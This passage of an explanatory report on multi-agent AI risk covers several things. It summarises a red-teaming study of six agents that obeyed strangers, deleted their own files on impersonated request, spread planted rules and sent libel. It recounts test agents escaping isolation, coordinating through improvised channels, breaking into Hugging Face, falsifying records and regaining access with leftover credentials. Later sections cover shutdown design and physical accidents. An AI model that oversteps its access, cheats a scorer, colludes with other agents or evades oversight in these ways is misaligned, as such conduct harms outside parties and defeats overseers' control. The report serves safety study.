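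### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks deliberately trying to cause such failures in six working agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw.

The agents had broad access. Each had its own virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, with 20 gigabytes of storage, and it ran day and night. They had email accounts and could talk to their owners, other people and other agents on Discord, a chat service. They could run any command, some of them with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. The paper presents eleven case studies of failures or risks:

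| Case study | What happened |
|---|---|
| Disproportionate response | Ash wiped its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret, but the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website |
| Instructions from strangers | Agents obeyed most requests from people who did not own them, and one handed over 124 email records |
| Sensitive information | Jarvis refused to give out a social security number, then disclosed it as part of a whole email |
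| Looping | Two agents talked to each other for at least nine days |
| Denial of service | A researcher's emails put an agent's mail server out of action |
| Provider's values | Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an unexplained error |
| Pressure through guilt | A researcher used a real privacy lapse to push Ash into agreeing to leave the chat server |
| Impersonation | A researcher copied the owner's display name, and Ash deleted its own memory and settings files on request |
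| Sharing skills | Doug taught Mira how to download research papers |
| Planted rules | A researcher controlled Ash through a document that the researcher could edit |
| Libel | Ash emailed a false accusation about an invented person to all its contacts |

The last of these took place after the two weeks had ended.

#### Runaway use of resources

The looping study began with a false alarm, when an owner shut down one of two agents because he or she thought they were stuck answering each other. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four ways of causing a real loop.

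First, they asked Ash to check its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. Next, they asked it to record the time of each check in the file it was monitoring. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

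In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code publicly to compare the two. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Ash had correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene.

Finally, a researcher who owned neither agent told both to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also began designing a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

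At $3 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost about 18 cents, so the conversation did almost no harm. The unlimited background jobs are more worrying because each one keeps using the owner's machine after everyone has forgotten the request that started it. Some later request will then slow the machine down, although it may be no larger than the others.

The denial-of-service study came closer to real damage. A researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each agent, without telling the owner, kept a file that grew with every exchange. She also sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, after which the mail server stopped working. Large attachments can fill any mailbox, whether or not an agent reads it, but the memory files grew because of the agents' behaviour. The researchers didn't test how long those files would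 take to cause a failure.

#### Practices that passed between agents

In the case of the planted rules, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash sent the link to Jarvis without being asked, so one person's edits could then have influenced two agents. Shapira and colleagues describe no harmful act by Jarvis as a result, so the case is good evidence that agents pass on unsafe rules, but not that the agents who receive the rules follow them.

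The agents also shared useful knowledge through the same kind of exchange. When Doug's instructions for downloading papers failed on Mira's machine, the two compared their set-ups and found a method that worked. In another case, a researcher asked both agents to move files, and Mira complied but Doug refused. After their owner reminded them to check their email, the agents summarised their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like manipulation. Mira then decided to stop complying.

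Doug's warning was one of five cases in which the agents behaved mostly safely. In the others, an agent refused to broadcast planted instructions to other agents, to forge the sender of an email, and to alter stored emails by bypassing the normal email program. Two agents also rejected a false claim that someone had hijacked their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was poor. They checked the claim by asking the owner on Discord, one of the supposedly hijacked accounts, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. A real hijacker could have passed the same check.

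Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The software was at an early stage, scheduled jobs often failed to run, and people prompted most of the agents' actions, so the agents were less independent than their access suggests. The study shows that these failures are possible with two capable models from early 2026 when people try to cause them. Some of the failures, such as the impersonation, have fairly simple partial fixes.

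### The attack on Hugging Face

An overload at OpenAI was also a sign of a much more serious problem. On 4 July 2026, agents that the company was testing sent so much traffic to an internal service for software packages that it stopped working. Staff investigating the outage discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service. The staff rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. Over the following days, agents in the new tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

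Two detailed reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

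The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

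#### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these 198. Agents looked for ways to cheat when they could not succeed honestly.

OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions from Hugging Face, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers. The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they did not simply submit the answers.

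According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they had. They had inferred that the check existed from a published paper about the test and repeated the claim to newcomers. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company partly because of an error that had spread among them, much as happened with the AI Village's contact list, but with far worse consequences.

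Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agent had still intruded into the company's systems.

#### The harm to the outside company

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained administrator access to a connected group of machines, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and put parts of it, some encrypted, in public repositories. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, but the change never reached released software.

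Hugging Face had to lock the agents out and replace the credentials they had taken. No published figure is known for the cost of this work. An assessor could start by counting the machines and credentials that need checking, since each takes staff time even if the agents did nothing with it. The agents also used an account belonging to a user of another storage service and broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers.

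#### Why communication mattered

Communication let the whole group benefit from one agent's success. When an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, it posted them for the others. The share of agents active on the message board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to above 90% after one agent proved that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers.

The agents also divided the work. One handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have.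 They base this judgement on the records, because nobody has run the same test with communication blocked.

Agents joined the attack even though they had described it in their recorded reasoning as unethical and outside their task. They expected to benefit from the shared research, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool and thinks this habit carried over to improvised channels. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, which would be a much larger case of the delegation problem described earlier.

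#### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The counts are probably reliable to within the stated gaps, but the accounts of what the agents were thinking deserve more caution.

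The investigators also could not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The attack had therefore largely faded before OpenAI noticed it and before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had developed in training.

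OpenAI's own report fills part of this gap. After an alert on 27 June, staff found the agents' message board and unusual activity on the internal network, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

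#### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, harmed people who had never agreed to take part. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

### Limits, expiry and shutdown

A limit on requests, like a spending cap, has to cover the whole group, since 1,200 agents that may each send 50 requests a minute could together send 60,000. Messages and storage need group limits too. The service should also reserve some capacity for staff so that they can log in and repair the system when it is overloaded.

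Automatic expiry gives every agent and background job an end date when it starts. If agents start 20 jobs a day and nobody stops them, 600 are running after 30 days, whereas expiry after two days limits the number to about 40. A person or a separate program has to approve any extension, because Flux would presumably have renewed its job for as long as Ash kept writing.

When an agent stops, the helpers it started may keep running. An agent with five helpers, each with five helpers of its own, makes a group of 31. If staff stop only the first agent, the other 30 keep spending money and holding credentials. The program that runs the agents should record which agent started each helper and scheduled job, so that stopping an agent also stops everything beneath it. It has to block new agents before it stops the existing ones, or a helper could start a replacement during the shutdown.

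An agent cannot be relied on to stop itself. In the study of pressure through guilt, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered again each time somebody wrote to it. Producing a complete list of running agents afterwards is also difficult. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but found another version still in use six days later.

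OpenAI is building tools to stop tests across the company by type of agent or task. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. The agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access, so a response within about an hour could have prevented much of the damage if the alarm had gone off in time. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this assessment after the event and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

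Shutting down agents also has to include removing what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage before they were stopped, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. Staff therefore need to revoke any credentials the stopped agents could have used and clear the places where those agents kept notes.

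Stopping an agent partway through a job can cause damage, whether a person halts it or its budget runs out. If someone had stopped Kiro after it deleted the environment but before it recreated it, the outage might have lasted longer. Before they stop an agent, staff need to know which steps it has completed, so they can choose between letting it finish and rebuilding the system themselves.

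## Assessing injury to people and physical damage

Medical treatment does not always restore a seriously injured person, so preventing failures matters more when people could be hurt than when only money or data is at risk. Safeguards that work after a failure, such as sprinklers, still help.

People also have less time to step in. The two airliners in the accident described below approached each other at about 365 metres a second, so it took them about 36 seconds to close the seven nautical miles that should have separated them. A car that brakes hard from 20 metres a second (72 km/h) stops in two and a half seconds.

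Physical agents can also hurt people who never agreed to the risk, such as a family living under a flight path or a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a driverless taxi. An assessor should therefore count everyone the machines could harm, including people who do not use them.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen, Germany, with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died. Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radio calls and radar data in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

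Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time left until they are closest. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS warns crews above 20,000 feet of traffic when 48 seconds are left. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. TCAS is not an autonomous agent in the strict sense, because the pilots carry out the manoeuvre. But at Überlingen, people died even though the two automated systems had agreed on a safe solution.

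Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, under the control of a Swiss centre in Zurich.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: climb. The crew is starting to descend | TCAS: descend. The crew obeys within seconds | |
| 21:35:03 | Crew confirms the controller's order | | Repeats the order to descend |
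| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: increase descent | |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent | Does not notice the report |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: increase climb | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then made matters worse by telling them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was approaching from their left.

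According to the FAA, both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's operator had taught its pilots to put the controller's instructions ahead of TCAS, and the Boeing's operator had taught the reverse. The next table shows what each combination of these priorities would have produced.

| | Boeing follows TCAS | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS** | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends | Tupolev climbs above the Boeing |
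| **Tupolev follows the controller** | Both descend and collide | Tupolev descends below the Boeing |

Only one of the four combinations leads to a collision. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, confirmed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's actual descent would have taken it about 1,100 feet below. If only the Tupolev had followed TCAS, a standard climb of 1,500 feet a minute, started within five seconds, would have put it roughly 750 feet above. (The two separation figures are rough arithmetic, not results from the investigation.) The controller's late order led to a collision only in combination with the Boeing's correct response to TCAS.

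The controller could not see the advisories TCAS had issued to the crews, so he depended on radio reports. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. The captain had been flying alone while his copilot was in the lavatory, and the frequency was busy. The report overlapped with a call from a third aircraft on another frequency.

Several other safeguards were missing that night. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. A single maintenance job had disabled both the visual collision alert on his screen and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, although the two looked like independent protections. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through. An audible alert sounded in Zurich 32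 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it.

### The rule that followed

On 1 October 2002 BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller told them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, amended its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* in November 2003 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). The amended text requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over it.

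A priority rule protects people only if everyone who may meet has the same one, and here the documents differed. A letter from ICAO (2002) quotes training guidance from 1997 under which pilots were already supposed to follow the advisory when it conflicted with the controller's instruction. But other documents described TCAS as a backup to the controller, and the Tupolev's manual gave the controller priority.

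A near miss in January 2001 had already given warning of this danger. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its TCAS then issued a climb advisory, but the crew kept descending, while a DC-10 descended on its own TCAS advisory. The 747 avoided a collision by diving abruptly, which seriously injured nine people on board. Japan's recommendations to ICAO came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

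ICAO could also have made a consistent rule by giving priority to the controller. According to its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), ICAO gave TCAS priority because a controller may not know about an advisory, whereas the advisories in the two aircraft complement each other. The controller's information can also be older. Zurich's radar picture, for example, was updated only every 12 seconds.

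EUROCONTROL (2007) describes a later conflict in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to climb and TCAS told it to descend. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. The rule that crews follow TCAS over the controller was written for this situation, but one incident is not enough to judge how well it works.

A software change to TCAS addressed pilots who still do the opposite of what it advises. At Überlingen, TCAS kept advising the Boeing to descend although the Tupolev was descending too. EUROCONTROL found that a modification already developed before the accident would have reversed the Boeing's advisory to a climb, which would have separated the aircraft if its crew had responded. The FAA dates the new version of TCAS, which allows more such reversals, to June 2008. An agent is safer if it checks whether the other agent is following the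 agreed plan. But changing the plan also needs coordination, or both agents may reverse at once and remain in conflict.

### A safe distance from the car ahead

Unlike TCAS units, most cars cannot coordinate with each other, so a self-driving car has to assume something about the driver ahead. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They accept that a car cannot avoid every accident, since one surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. They want the rules to keep a car from ever causing an accident, so that there would be no accidents if every car followed them.

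Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, set out the rule for following another car. The minimum distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2c)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind starts to brake after a response time ρ, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than c. If the result is negative, the distance is zero.

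Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the car behind brakes at 4 m/s² and the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s².

- During the response time the car behind travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 55.1 m to stop.
- The car ahead stops in 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m.

The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m.

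If the car behind assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the calculation allows the car ahead 33.3 m to stop, and the safe distance falls by more than 8 m, to about 32.0 m. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it at about 8.2 m/s, or 29 km/h. It is easy to assume the lower figure by mistake. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes several models of how a driver reacts, and gives braking rates of 6 m/s² for one and 7.59 m/s² for another.

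The distance is sensitive to the other inputs too:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 9.8 m/s² | 45.0 m |
| Car behind brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Response time is 2 seconds | 91.0 m |

The common advice to stay two seconds behind gives 40 m at 20 m/s, almost the same as the formula. At 30 m/s it gives 60 m, but the formula gives about 79 m.

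#### What the proof covers

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that cars obeying the distance rule do not collide, within a mathematical model of their motion. The proof assumes correct inputs. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, stresses that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

Koopman and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a car can know these inputs for certain. The owner of the car ahead may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Overheating, water or wear may have weakened the brakes of the car behind. Hills and bends change how well both cars can stop. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity, but some can.

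They also found that the formula can give too short a distance because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose that both travel at 20 m/s, but the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead only at 4 m/s². The car ahead takes so long to stop that the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car ahead starts to slow down half a second before the car behind reacts. The car behind gains about 1.9 m before braking brings it down to the speed of the car ahead, so it needs at least that much space. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for such cases.

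Conditions can also change while a car is braking. Suppose the car behind keeps the full 40.4 m, but runs onto ice as it starts to brake and slows at only 2 m/s², while the car ahead stops on dry road. The car behind then hits the car ahead at about 53 km/h, although both drivers kept to the rule.

A car that always assumed the worst would avoid many of these accidents, but it would leave such long gaps that few people would want it. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right set. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the distance continuously. It ties the braking term to the reported road surface and adds a margin that grows with speed and poor visibility, and is zero when visibility is perfect.

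Cars could also send each other their maximum braking rates. If both can brake at 8 m/s² and have exchanged this information, a gap of 12.8 m is enough in the example. But the car behind would then depend on a message that might be wrong, and the kind of error that makes an office agent waste a plane ticket could cause a crash at this distance.

### Language models that control machines

Response time matters most for a machine that waits for a language model's output before acting. A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s that waits two seconds for that output travels four metres before it starts to brake, which is too far if a worker steps out from behind a shelf. With the 0.5-second response time, it would travel one metre. In the car example, a two-second wait raises the safe distance from 40.4 m to 91 m.

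A language model can therefore choose a robot's destination or the order of its tasks, but a faster and simpler program should control the brakes and be able to override the model. The faster program also protects against the model's mistakes if it has its own sensors. If it relies on the model for information about the road surface, it will repeat the model's error.

In the simulations described earlier, identical models kept choosing the same object, and models with different driving rules blocked emergency vehicles. Groups of real machines might fail in similar ways. If real robot arms chose the same object, for example, they could collide. But the failure rates in these simulations are weak evidence of how often real machines would injure people.

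### The fire at Ocado's warehouse

On 16 July 2021 a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots collect groceries for the online supermarket Ocado. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots on the grid where they travel.

London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended. The call came at 12:42, and firefighters had the fire under control at 02:17, more than 13 hours later. About 800 staff had left before the brigade arrived, and nobody was hurt. Ocado said the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and robots were filling orders there again the following week.

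The losses went beyond the damaged area. The site handled up to 150,000 orders a week, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* (2021), so each day it was out of use put up to about 21,000 orders at risk. Ocado cancelled thousands of orders and filled others from elsewhere in its network. An assessor should record the property damage, the lost business and the danger to 800 people separately.

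Ocado did not explain in its statement why the robots collided. The three might have received conflicting routes, or one might have broken down in the path of the others, and each cause would need a different remedy. The account of a collision also comes from Ocado, since the fire brigade's report dates from the next morning, when the cause was still under investigation.

The limited damage is better evidence about fire protection than about collision avoidance. Ocado credits measures it introduced after a safety review in 2019, the year an electrical fault started a fire that destroyed its warehouse in Andover. Those measures did not depend on how a fire started, so they also worked against one caused by a collision between robots.

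### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority. People had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

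Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice. The power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and Waymo accepts that slow answers added to congestion "in some cases".

The surge is the best-supported explanation for the delays. Waymo gave it in its own account and at the hearing, even though it reflected badly on the company's preparations. It is less clear how many of the 1,500 cars stalled because of the surge. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the power cut and dark traffic lights, and traffic would have trapped some of its cars even if every request had been answered instantly. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had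 blocked traffic or how many remote workers the company had for each car.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests other possible causes, which he labels as speculation. The power cut may have interrupted wireless communication, the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have managed the queue badly. He adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so the company may have needed to free them in a particular order. For example, if car A blocks car B and car B blocks car C, answering C first frees none of them.

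An invented example shows why a fleet is vulnerable to such a surge. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each request takes one person two minutes. Ten people can just handle the resulting 300 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, more than about 350 in an hour is rare, so a few extra staff are enough. But if a power cut makes every car ask twice an hour, the 3,000 requests need 100 people. Independent requests average out as a fleet grows, but requests with a common cause do not.

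Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. They became a hazard when the fleet and the power cut were both large. The company is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood could still cause every car to send a request at once about a different problem.

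### Recorded injuries and feared ones

The physical cases above differ greatly in how much harm people actually suffered.

| Case | Recorded harm | Feared harm |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2001 | Nine serious injuries | A collision between two airliners, one with over 400 people on board |
| Überlingen, 2002 | 71 deaths, two aircraft destroyed, damage to fields and forest | Wreckage falling on the town |
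| Erith, 2021 | No injuries, damage to less than 1% of the grid, cancelled orders | Fire reaching staff before they could leave |
| San Francisco, 2025 | An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, firefighters blocked at two fires | Death or worse injury because help came late |
| Simulated driving by language models | None | A real ambulance unable to get through |

The recorded deaths and serious injuries come from the aviation cases, in which pilots flew the aircraft and controllers gave some of the orders. These cases are strong evidence that conflicting instructions can kill people, but weak evidence of how often fully autonomous machines kill people. The recorded cases also do not show how common each kind of accident is, because investigators and journalists concentrate on dramatic events.

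The San Francisco case is difficult to classify because SFCTA reported the delay to the ambulance but not whether it worsened anyone's condition. The delay is a loss to the emergency service, but it counts as an injury only if it harmed a patient. An assessor can find out by following up with the hospital, but a company reviewing only its own cars' records would not. Counting only injuries caused by contact with the cars would miss any such harm.

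### Keeping apart, giving way and stopping

Separation rules keep machines far enough apart for somebody to correct a mistake, so it helps to convert each distance into time. When Zurich's radar was in its reduced mode, the minimum distance between aircraft rose from five nautical miles to seven. At the speed the two aircraft were converging, the extra two miles added about ten seconds. The controller noticed the danger only seven seconds before the aircraft crossed the seven-mile limit, so most of the benefit of the wider separation depended on an alert that was no longer on his screen.

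In a warehouse, a fence or a floor area closed to people can prevent injuries without anyone having to predict how the robots will behave. The protection ends when a worker has to go in to remove a broken robot, so the robots nearby need to stop and stay stopped until the worker has left. Where people and robots have to share a space, lower speeds shorten the robots' stopping distance. Halving a robot's speed halves the distance it covers before it reacts and cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

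Priority rules determine which agent gives way when separation fails. They have to cover every agent that may meet, which one company can arrange in its own warehouse but not on a public road or in the sky. An international body had to settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic controllers when their instructions conflict. The rules should also work when communication fails. If two robots meet in a narrow aisle and each is programmed to wait for the other, neither moves. A fixed rule, such as having the lower-numbered robot reverse, avoids this without any messages.

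Stopping is the usual response when an agent doesn't know what to do. When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for four years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He suggests that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not be classed as able to manage without a human. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre.

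A sudden stop also endangers people in the vehicle behind. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 25 m, and the car behind needs a gap of about 40 m. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 100 m and ten seconds, but the car behind, with the same response and brakes, needs a gap of only about 1.5 m by the corrected formula. If a self-driving car's system is uncertain but there is no obstacle ahead, the car should therefore slow down gently and look for a place to pull over.

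Where a car stops should not depend on a remote worker's answer. The car could wait, say, 20 seconds for help and then move to the kerb by itself if that is safe. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, which kept them from all joining the traffic at once. Operators also need enough people and vehicles to clear the machines that cannot move. At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on firefighters and police to do this.

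A good test of self-driving cars would switch off every traffic light in a simulated city, cut communication with some of the cars, and send an ambulance through. It should measure how many cars end up stopped in traffic lanes, how long each one stays there and how late the ambulance arrives. Testing only whether one car stops safely at one dark junction would have missed most of what went wrong in San Francisco.

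## Estimating likelihood and severity

Estimating harm takes four steps. The assessor lists the possible failures, estimates how often each will happen, estimates how severe each would be, and then considers whether several would happen together. The last step matters little with one agent, but with a thousand agents it can matter more than the other three.

Most of the list comes from the system's design, including its handoffs, shared records, feedback loops and credentials. Frequency is easier to estimate in pieces:

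harmful errors per month = tasks per month × share of tasks that contain a hazard × chance that the agent errs when it meets the hazard × chance that no safeguard catches the error

In an invented example, a shop's agents handle 10,000 refunds a month. One in 200 is for an order priced in a foreign currency, the agents misread a quarter of those prices, and a later check catches 80% of the mistakes. That leaves 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2.5 wrong refunds a month.

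An estimate of severity needs to cover a range of outcomes, because the typical loss can be far below the average. Suppose that 90% of the wrong refunds cost £40, 9% cost £400 and 1% cost £20,000. The average is £272, and £200 of that comes from the £20,000 refunds. At 2.5 wrong refunds a month, the shop should expect to lose about £680 a month, but an assessor who used the typical £40 would estimate £100. A £20,000 mistake happens about once in 40 months, so a year of the shop's own records will probably not contain one.

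The shop can count its refunds and foreign-currency orders and test how often the agents misread them. Public incident records are useful for listing possible failures, but they cannot be used to estimate how often those failures happen, though people also quote them for that.

### What incident registers contain

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the largest register made specifically for agents. The researchers searched 17 kinds of public source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. One curator labelled the records and a second person, who could see those labels, checked them, so the check does not measure whether two people would independently agree. The researchers'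 employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

The register separates realised harm from failures that somebody only demonstrated. Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. The share depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
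| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Weakness reported to the vendor or by it | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

If security researchers had published 100 fewer harmless findings, the overall share of records involving realised harm would have been 184 of 387, or 48%, with no change in how agents behaved. Physical machines without generative AI are a more extreme case, since 43 of their 44 records in the register involve realised harm. That 98% is not the rate at which these machines hurt people, because robots that work properly are rarely reported.

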